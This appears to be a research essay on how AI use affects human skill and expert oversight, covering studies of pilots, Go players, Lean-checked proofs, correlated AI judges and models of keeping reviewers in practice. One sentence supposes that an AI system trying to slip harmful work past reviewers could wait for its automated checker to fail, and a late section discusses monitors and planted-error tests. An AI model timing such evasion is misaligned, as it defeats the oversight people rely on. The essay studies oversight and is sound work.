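Yao's own study tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao looked for a pattern that AI help might leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those who showed the pattern more strongly improved about 6% less than average. Among recent users who reached an international contest that bans AI, those who shifted more toward the pattern were on higher-scoring teams. Perhaps people who expect to compete without AI take care to learn from it. But good programmers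 also solve more problems at the first attempt, and Yao couldn't observe who used AI.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors and lawyers have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off different amounts of automation and grading how well the pilots flew.

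The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read their instruments reasonably well, though many said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some lost track of the aircraft's position without the map display, didn't know which navigation step came next, or didn't recognize that an instrument had failed.

This supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. Hand skills that pilots had learned thoroughly early in their careers lasted better than her account of plant operators would suggest, but their thinking skills were weaker, as she would have expected. The researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost, and some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map.

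The pilots' thinking skills are the closer comparison for law and most of medicine. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the thinking tasks. Pilots who kept following the flight in their heads may have been practicing those skills. A doctor who decides what a scan shows before looking at the AI's answer may benefit in the same way, though the simulator study can't prove it.

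### Go and chess players

Professional players of the board game Go improved after computers overtook them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong programs soon became available for anyone to study. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used such a program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. The players also tried more moves that nobody had played before.

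A program rated the moves, so players who had only memorized the openings that other programs play most would also have seemed to improve. Chess ratings don't have this weakness, because they depend on whom players beat. Research by Gaessler and Piezunka, which Yao summarizes, found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Lower-rated players gained most, and players at world-champion level didn't improve.

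Go and chess players have to remember and understand what a program showed them, because serious competitions forbid computer help. They also find out within hours of starting a game whether the lesson worked. A lawyer, by contrast, can keep the AI open all day and may wait years to find out that a contract was bad. If professionals are to learn from AI as these players did, employers will probably have to make them do some work without it and tell them how well they did.

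### What this means for experts

The evidence that AI can prevent people from learning is stronger than the evidence that it reduces skill they already have. In randomized trials, people learned less when AI gave them solutions during practice. For established experts, the main evidence of harm is the Polish colonoscopy study, whose results have other plausible explanations. The senior patent lawyers improved, and the experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear change. AI use therefore seems to put skill at greater risk for trainees, and for experts entering a new field, than for people doing familiar work.

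Most of these results cover short periods. The learning trials lasted from minutes to months, and the Polish doctors had used AI for about three months. A surgeon who relies on AI for 20 years may lose skills that they would still have after three months. Of the colonoscopy studies, only the Japanese one followed doctors through years of continuous use.

Few of the studies tested oversight directly. The debugging questions and the simulated instrument failures came close, and people had particular trouble with both. The colonoscopy studies measured whether doctors could find adenomas without AI. Doctors probably need that skill to notice what the software misses, but the studies don't show that they would notice it while the software was running.

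None of these studies tested people who are paid to train AI. A doctor who uses detection software hands over part of the search, while one who writes a rubric to train AI still has to decide what a good answer contains. Skill losses or gains among AI users are therefore weak evidence of how training AI affects its trainers' skills.

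## Which kinds of oversight still need human experts

Losing a skill weakens oversight only where a check depends on that skill. Checks on AI's work fall into four kinds, based on who can do them, and a single legal memo may need all four.

| Who can check | What they check in the memo |
|---|---|
| A program | Whether every ruling it cites exists |
| A non-expert with AI help | Whether a cited ruling contains the dates and sums that the memo reports |
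| A practiced expert | Whether the memo leaves out an argument that the other side will use |
| No expert | How courts will treat a new kind of contract over the next 30 years |

Losing expertise does the most harm where only a practiced expert can do the check. If a firm lost all its experienced lawyers, a program could still look up the rulings, and a clerk with an AI assistant could still compare the dates. But nobody would notice the missing argument. The 30-year forecast would be little worse, because no lawyer could have confirmed it anyway.

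Catalini and colleagues sort work by how much it costs to automate and to check. Work that is cheap to automate and affordable to check belongs to the Safe Industrial Zone. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check belongs to the Runaway Risk Zone, where companies are tempted to use AI's output unchecked. A shortage of experts makes their time more expensive, so it can move a task from the safe zone to the risky one even if the AI stays the same.

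### Mathematics, where a program can check the proof

A formal proof is an argument written in enough detail for a computer to check every step against the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean is the software mathematicians most often use for this. It eases what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck, which arises because no researcher can personally check every result. AI can now write much of the Lean code, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers.

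In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, about 45% of them with Lean code. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need about 14 years to referee them all. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that none of the three had Lean code. Lean rejects proofs with such errors, so the withdrawals support the case for machine checking.

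People still have to check whether the code states the theorem the mathematician meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard shows two lines of Lean code that look like this theorem but allow a, b and c to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the coded statement is false, and nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it and only someone who knows what the theorem should mean will notice the mistake.

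For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its code states a lesser result from the paper.

Checking a theorem's statement can take much less work than checking its proof. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. At a minute a line, a mathematician could read those in about 93 hours, compared with more than 4,000 hours for all the code. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the theorem's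 exceptional cases. Checking them would require knowing both group theory and Lean.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition in a shared library could spoil every later result that uses it. A proof checker also doesn't test some things, such as whether a correct proof violates academic standards. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports on a dispute over such standards.

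Few professions have anything like Lean. Nobody has written a formal statement of what counts as sound legal advice, for example. Programmers have automated tests, but these cover only the cases someone thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that AI-written code was correct because it passed its tests.

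### What non-experts can check with AI help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) measured how well people without special training can check facts. People recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and an AI fact-checker built for the study did the same. In some arrangements, people decided the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, and the fact-checker decided the rest.

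| Who decided | Sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people, unaided | 80.6% |
| The AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| The fact-checker, with unaided people deciding the 280 | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People improved on the AI because they made different mistakes. On the 280 sentences, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority answer from unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

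When people saw the web pages and quotations that the AI had found, their individual accuracy on these sentences rose from about 69% to 73%. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if it was right but worse if it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. An assistant for non-experts should therefore probably supply evidence and let them draw their own conclusions.

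Even the best arrangement left errors. The published figures imply that the AI fact-checker misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that nobody reviewed because it was confident about them, while people with evidence misjudged about 43 of the other 280. About three quarters of the errors were therefore in sentences that nobody reviewed. A company using this method would also need people to check some of the confident answers.

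Comparing a sentence with a web page takes no professional training, but the experiment doesn't show that the same help would let a clerk notice an argument missing from a memo, since no quotation in the memo would point to it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists can't reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate or whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound.

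### Where experts still catch more

Research is hard to check automatically, because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on an AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

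The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drawn conclusions the evidence didn't support. A second attempt at one of the questions, with a different company's model, failed in similar ways. The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues consider the poor quality unambiguous. Stronger models have come out since.

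Experts may not have been necessary to reject these papers. The agents had to send their drafts for AI review, and those reviews raised many of the faults that the authors later found. Over dozens of rounds, the reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. But the experiment included no good paper, so it doesn't show whether the AI reviewers could have recognized one or would have rejected anything they were sent.

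A professional title doesn't guarantee a good check either. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Those reviewers were often new to the subject and short of time, while the authors in the 2026 study had worked on the exact question and spent days on each review. This kind of check requires recent practice on similar problems as well as a degree.

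*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a larger disagreement between experts and an AI judge over summaries of scientific literature, some written by people and some by AI. The AI judge agreed moderately well with the experts on whether a summary covered the expected papers, but struggled to tell good analysis from plausible mistakes. The experts ranked the human summaries first, but the AI judge rated their overall usefulness at 310 and that of GPT-5.2's summaries at 2,490, on a scale like the one for chess players. It may have mistaken fluent, AI-like prose for quality. The judge was a single model that nobody had adjusted to match experts' judgments, so other judges may do much better.

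Instructions can greatly affect how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models missed most of the 145 errors that researchers had planted in papers. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify what they read roughly doubled the number they found.

### Using AI to check AI

If AI can check AI well enough, a shortage of experts matters much less. An AI checker can read everything, costs little, and improves as models do. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was already more accurate than a typical person. The AI reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study found real faults, and a person can often confirm a fault more easily than find it.

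An AI judge needs access to the evidence, just as a person does. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested AI judges with and without the source document behind an answer. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, judges that couldn't see the document scored between 56% and 59%, and using a more capable model barely helped. With the document, the worst judge scored 78%. A company could fix this kind of weakness by giving the judges the evidence, without hiring experts.

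Shared errors are harder to fix. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because a blind spot in the model that does the work may also exist in the model that checks it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges are wrong about the same questions. They summarize a panel by the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information:

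independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. The table shows results for 400 pairs of answers, where each judge had to pick the better answer in each pair.

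| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The same six and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

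If GPT, Claude and Grok had made unrelated errors, a majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time:

0.92³ + 3 × 0.92² × 0.08 ≈ 0.98

The panel was right 93.3% of the time, so the vote removed only about a sixth of a single judge's errors. Using models from three companies protected against errors much less than it seemed to. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to. It also made the majority vote slightly more accurate, though still less accurate than a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok.

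The correlation may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong about a pair, every good judge will disagree with it and appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding mistakes to the key barely affected the results for small models, but small models make so many errors of their own that a few mistakes in the key matter less. For judges that are right 92% of the time, even two or three mistakes per hundred pairs in the key could account for a large share of the apparent errors.

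Other research has also found that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated. One possible reason is that the people who scored the answers followed conventions the rubric didn't state.

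Paid expert work could make it more common for an AI model and the model that checks it to share the same errors. Suppose a group of lawyers writes rubrics that never mention whether a contract is enforceable abroad. A developer uses the rubrics to train one model to draft contracts and another to check them. The drafting model learns to leave the issue out, and the checking model learns not to look for it. A separate group of lawyers who had seen neither the rubrics nor the AI's checks would be more likely to notice the omission.

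Human experts who learned from the same textbooks also share errors, and Hossain and colleagues didn't compare AI panels with human ones. People are useful on a panel if their errors differ from the AI's, even when they make more. That was true in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where people did better on the sentences the AI was unsure about. People who mostly learn a subject from AI may make the same mistakes it does, and would then be less useful as checkers.

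Somebody also has to measure the AI checker's accuracy. *Pramana* (2026) describes this as a regress, since measuring a checker requires correct answers, and producing those answers is the problem the checker was supposed to solve. A stronger AI model can supply them, but then someone has to measure that model's accuracy. Lean stops the regress for mathematical proofs, and a laboratory test or a patient's recovery sometimes stops it in medicine. In much of law and research, the best available answers come from experts.

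*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* found that a leading model agreed much less with expert consensus when it hadn't been calibrated to experts' reasoning, and that rewriting its instructions didn't close the gap. The recorded expert judgments that help AI replace experts may therefore also produce better AI checkers, at least for errors the experts knew to write down.

### Work that no single expert can check

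Some AI work is too broad for one person to judge. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight may sometimes be impossible, and warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

Several experts can sometimes evaluate work that none of them could evaluate alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI system's accuracy from people who can only say which answers are wrong. Suppose a patient has one of five rare diseases, each treated by a different specialty. A hospital picks one of the five specialists at random, who can say whether the patient has the disease that the specialist treats but can't tell the other four apart. If the specialist says no, the hospital has ruled out one of the four wrong answers. An AI system that always named the correct disease would never name the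 one that the specialist had ruled out. In this simple case:

accuracy = 1 − (number of possible answers − 1) × share of cases in which the AI named the ruled-out answer

If the AI named the ruled-out disease in 5% of these cases, its accuracy would be 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%. The hospital would know the AI's accuracy but not which patients it had misdiagnosed.

This method requires a competent specialist in each of the five fields. If one specialty disappeared, the hospital couldn't rule out the disease in that field, and the estimate would no longer cover it. So losing experts can also weaken oversight of work that no one expert could check alone, although each loss removes only part of the check.

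### How much is left for experts to check

Better tools are making experts less necessary for some checks. Lean can check many proofs automatically, and Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that AI has formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges. Fact-checking assistants let non-experts do work that might once have required a researcher.

But AI also produces more work to check. Suppose a law firm produces 100 memos a week, 40 of which need an experienced lawyer's review. With AI it produces 1,000, and better tools cut the share that needs such a review to 20%. Experienced lawyers now have 200 memos a week to review, five times as many as before.

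AI is also taking on harder tasks. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check widens as computing gets cheaper, because human time doesn't. This prediction assumes certain cost curves, and nobody has counted expert checks across a profession. The share of work that needs an expert's check is probably falling in mathematics and software, where machine checks are good. In fields such as law, the total number of expert checks could rise even if the share falls.

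### Learning to judge without doing the work

If people could learn to check work they had never done, employers could train checkers directly, and the loss of beginners' jobs would matter less for oversight. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) argues that whether people can learn this depends on the check. Some checks are limited and take little effort, while others take almost as much competence as doing the work. A student can check the solution to a calculus problem by reversing the calculation, which is often far easier than finding the solution. To judge whether a mathematical model of an epidemic makes sensible assumptions, the student would need to know nearly as much as the person who built it.

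Jain and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can get better at simple checks by practicing them. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, even though they hadn't written any of the sentences. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker participants dropping out. In that round, the AI's evidence no longer helped participants on the hard sentences, and seeing its reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

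Evidence from programming points the other way. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, AI help lowered developers' quiz scores most on questions about finding errors, which suggests that writing code yourself helps you find errors in it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which developers who supervised AI agents became mentally distant from the code and had trouble fixing even simple problems.

Examiners seem to judge an AI's grading partly by grading the same work themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people with expertise in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading every test themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which saved no time. Later they considered checking only some tests, such as those with no points or full points, where they expected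 the AI to do worse. Both approaches drew on their knowledge of grading. The researchers didn't measure how many errors anyone found, so a person trained only to look for AI's typical mistakes might have done as well.

In some jobs, doing the work and checking it are almost the same skill. A radiologist's ordinary work is to judge images, so reading scans without AI is practice at both. Lawyers and programmers have to produce something before it can be checked, and the World Economic Forum essay asks when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would stop noticing strategic omissions. Unlike a wrong date, an omission isn't on the page, so reviewers notice it only if they expected something else to be there. Lawyers who have drafted many contracts have had to decide what to include, so omissions are probably the hardest errors to learn to catch by reviewing alone.

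### How many experts it takes

Expert-written tests of AI have required only hundreds of people. HealthBench used 262 physicians. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. Agreement among the graders was limited, so adding more of them would not necessarily have produced a clearer standard.

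A small group can also audit a large amount of work by sampling it. Suppose an AI system has approved a million memos, and experts recheck a random selection and find no errors. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then below roughly:

highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ (memos rechecked × share of errors the experts catch)

If experts catch every error, finding none in a random sample of 300 memos puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1%, and the limit would be nearly the same if the sample came from 10 million memos. If they catch only half of the errors, the limit rises to 2%, and they need to find no errors in 600 memos to bring it back to 1%. More reviewers can make up for this weakness. But extra checks won't reveal an error that none of the experts can recognize, such as a missing argument that only people who have drafted contracts would expect. For such errors, keeping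 a few very good experts is worth more than hiring many mediocre ones.

Sampling is much less practical for rare disasters. Even perfect experts would have to check 300,000 cases and find no fatal errors to show that such errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 cases. At an hour per case, that is 150 years of full-time work for one person.

Sampling also doesn't protect the people outside the sample. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting a report on a particular patient, from systemic oversight, which looks for problems across many cases and leads to changes in the AI system. A few experts may be enough for systemic oversight, but real-time oversight needs someone to check every case that matters, so the number of people required depends on how long each check takes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that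 court staff typically spend about four minutes on a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit. At that pace, one full-time person could review 30,000 a year. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers needed days for each paper.

### Who pays the experts

AI developers commission many of these evaluations of their own products. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the best-known claims that AI outperforms experts come from its developers. For example, OpenAI ran GDPval. By contrast, the organizers of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad certified the gold-medal score of a Google DeepMind model.

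A developer can influence the result even if every physician on the project grades honestly, because the developer decides which questions to ask, whom to hire and whether to publish. Hiding which model wrote each answer keeps graders from favoring one, but it doesn't correct for questions the developer left out.

The secrecy of paid training work can both help and hurt experts' independence. A contractor who doesn't know who the client is has little reason to flatter its model. But platforms can drop contractors at any time and forbid them to discuss their projects, so a doctor who notices a dangerous pattern in a model's answers may have nobody to tell except the company that sells the data.

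Independent reviewers will be harder to find if a profession shrinks. Suppose only 50 people can judge AI's work in a medical subspecialty, and 40 of them earn part of their income from AI developers. A regulator that needs six independent reviewers would have ten candidates. If both groups later shrank by half, it would have only five. The World Economic Forum essay describes a similar problem at the European Union's AI Office, which has to get much of its expertise from the organizations it regulates.

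An evaluation isn't necessarily biased because a developer paid for it, and unpaid reviewers can have a stake too. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, were authors with a stake in their own methods. It would be safer for developers to pay into a common fund and for someone else to choose the experts and guarantee their right to publish. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews along with much of the agents' work, so that other experts could judge whether the rejections were fair.

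## How much human skill to keep in reserve, and how to keep it

While an AI checker works well, a law firm needs few people who can find errors without it. It needs more when the checker goes offline or handles a new kind of contract badly. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how much of this skill an organization will choose to keep, and how much it would need to meet a fixed standard. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

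### Measuring how well people find errors

A reviewer who rejects every memo catches every error, so a measure of skill has to count false alarms too. The sensitivity index, written d′, does this:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of flawed memos the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound memos the reviewer flags. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645.

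Suppose a lawyer working without AI reviews 100 memos that contain a wrong deadline and 100 that are sound. The lawyer flags 50 of the flawed memos and five of the sound ones, so d′ is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. A colleague who flags 79 of the flawed memos and 20 of the sound ones has almost exactly the same d′. The colleague catches more errors only because they object more readily.

In Gan and Gan's model, people and the checker each supply evidence, and the squares of their sensitivities add up:

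d′² = baseline + skill + checker

- The baseline is what people can detect with no training for the task.
- Skill is what training and practice add.
- The last term is what the automated checker adds.

The squares add because the noise in independent clues partly cancels out. A reviewer with four equally good clues is twice as sensitive as a reviewer with one.

The lawyer's d′² is 2.71, with 0.25 from the baseline and 2.46 from skill. A checker that adds 6.25 raises the total to 8.96 and d′ to 2.99. The lawyer then catches 91% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate.

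This sum assumes that the lawyer and the checker make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to overlook the same things, the checker will add less than 6.25.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

In Gan and Gan's main example, people lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. Practice is costly because people do work by hand that AI could do faster. The organization knows that the checker will sometimes fail, and it pays for all the harm from missed errors. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimizes its total expected cost.

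Making reviewers more skilled helps them catch few additional errors when the checker is already very good. If reviewers' skill rises from 1 to 2, the share of errors they catch rises by about 14 percentage points with no checker, 9 points with the weakest checker in the example, and only 0.2 points with the best. The organization with the best checker therefore has little reason to pay for practice.

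The table shows where three organizations end up after their checkers have worked for a long time, and what happens when the checkers then fail.

| Checker | Share of routine practice kept | Skill kept | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
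| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real organization. A period could be a month or a year.

The organization with the best checker starts the outage with staff who catch only slightly more than the roughly 13% of errors that people with no training for the task would catch. It begins to retrain them at once, and they regain most of their lost skill within ten periods.

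Its choice still makes financial sense. Over the long run, including both working periods and outages, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker. During outages, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other organization.

The long-run average is misleading if errors become more common during outages, for example because the same software update disables the checker and introduces mistakes. An AI system trying to get harmful work past its reviewers could also wait for the checker to fail.

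The simulated checkers are out of service a fifth of the time, usually for about eight periods in a row. If outages were rarer but just as long, an organization would have even less reason to keep people in practice.

Gan and Gan's result also suggests how paid expert work could weaken oversight without displacing anyone. If experts' rubrics produce a better checker, employers may decide their staff no longer need to practice checking by hand.

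The result does not hold for every tool. A tool whose output only a specialist can interpret, for example, makes expertise more valuable. Even in the model, skill and a weak checker can reinforce each other when the organization tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3%.

### How large a reserve has to be

An organization that starts training people when its checker fails has to manage with its existing staff until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill it needs at the start:

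starting skill = required skill ÷ (share of skill that survives each period)^(delay − 1)

The delay is the number of periods before new training helps. If people lose 10% of their skill each period, training takes four periods, and the required skill is 1, the organization has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

| Period of the outage | Skill if it starts at 1 | Skill if it starts at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
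| First | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Second | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| Third | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| Fourth | 0.73 | 1.00 |

An organization needs a much larger reserve of skill when training takes a long time. If training takes 12 periods, the organization would have to start with about 3.2 times the skill it requires.

An organization needs a smaller reserve if it is already training people. If enough trainees qualify each period to add 0.1, they replace what the others lose, and the organization can start at 1. The calculation leaves out any skill that staff may regain by checking work by hand during the outage.

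### The cost of a minimum standard

Gan and Gan also calculate how much an organization's total cost rises if it must be able to catch at least half of the errors whenever its checker fails. Without this requirement, the total cost per period, including the harm from missed errors, is 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the best. The requirement adds nothing with the two weaker checkers, because those organizations already keep enough skill. It adds 0.106, or about 15%, with the best checker.

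That brings the total to 0.807, so the organization with the best checker still has the lowest costs. A minimum standard like this would not give companies a reason to avoid better AI. But stricter standards require much more skill. To catch 90% of errors without a checker, the middle organization would need about 3.4 times the skill it keeps.

Legal liability could get companies to keep more skill by making them pay for the harm they cause, but it does not guarantee a minimum level of skill. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that cover rare disasters. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organization with the middle checker keeps enough skill to catch 50% of errors when the checker fails if it pays for all the harm, but only 23% if it pays for 30% of the harm. The organization with the best checker catches only 21.5% even though it pays for all the harm, as do all the organizations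 in the table.

Organizations can also protect people without keeping more skill in reserve, for example by accepting more false alarms during an outage. If the organization with the best checker raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, it catches 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. But it also has to recheck 200 of every 1,000 sound memos instead of 50.

Other options are to use a second checker with different weaknesses, bring in outside experts, or stop work until the checker is back. A law firm can often hold a memo for a day, but a hospital can't wait that long to read the scan of a patient who may be having a stroke, so it has a greater need for people who can read scans unaided.

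### Rules that require practice

Proposals to maintain human skill act on different links in the chain from recorded expertise to weaker oversight.

| Remedy | Link it addresses | Who pays at first |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Experts lose skill they had | Employers, through slower work |
| Tests with planted errors | Oversight weakens and nobody notices | Employers or regulators |
| Simulation | Beginners and experts get too little practice | Employers, schools or trainees |
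| Paid apprenticeships | Firms hire fewer beginners | Employers or governments |
| Levies on AI developers | Firms hire fewer beginners, because training them loses money | AI developers |
| Collective bargaining over data | Experts' records enter AI training on the buyer's terms | AI developers |

Reactor operators at American nuclear power plants work under some of the most detailed practice rules. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires them to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, about 11% of a full-time job. Operators who fall short have to complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before they can resume work. All operators also take an operating test every year.

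Airline pilots have to make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator, according to the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

The pilots' rule sets no minimum amount of hand flying. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has encouraged hand flying since 2013, but Gan and Gan note that a government audit three years later found the agency poorly placed to know how often pilots did it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) still covers hand flying as guidance and recommended practice. EASA, Europe's aviation safety agency, says its own recommendations are not mandatory.

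A rule requiring AI overseers to do a minimum amount of practice would have to count only work done without AI and require employers to record it. Otherwise a radiologist could meet the minimum by approving AI-generated reports.

The evidence that recent practice helps is better than the evidence for any particular minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach more strongly than total experience did. Pilots with more recent practice may have differed in other ways, so the study does not show how much requiring a minimum would improve anyone's flying.

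*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulated a rule that people work without AI one day a week. Their skill was 92% higher with the rule than without it (0.305 versus 0.159 on the model's scale). This is also a simulation, so it is not a reliable guide to the size of the gain in a real hospital.

The more AI speeds up work, the more output is lost to a weekly AI-free day. If AI doubles a lawyer's output from one memo a day to two, an AI-free day cuts the weekly total from ten memos to nine, a loss of 10%. If AI raises output to ten memos a day, the total falls from 50 to 41, a loss of 18%. Employers will therefore have more reason to resist requiring AI-free days as AI improves.

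A cheaper method is to have experts record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends this for hospitals. It also proposes that defense and aerospace organizations rotate operators through periods of unaided work and track their unaided performance as closely as the condition of their equipment. The paper is theoretical and did not test these measures.

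### Tests with planted errors

An employer can test whether reviewers still catch mistakes by planting known errors in work that experts have already verified, then counting how many the reviewers flag. Practice records don't show this, because they track only how much work people did without AI.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such tests for companies that develop the most advanced AI. AI monitors now do most of the checking of AI research at these companies and pass suspicious activity to people. The paper reports that no company has run a comparable test of those people, or at least none has shared one publicly.

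The paper recommends measuring how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors flag 80% of the flaws and the reviewers recognize 70% of those, the company catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% and misses 44%. A test of the reviewers alone would not count the flaws that never reached them. The paper also proposes timing each stage, from the AI's action to the monitor's alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the fix.

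Good planted errors take work to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers using 100 errors planted in psychology papers, based on a list of 62 error types. The first set was so basic that leading AI models found the errors easily. Making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Deletion is especially useful for testing human experts because omissions are hard to notice.

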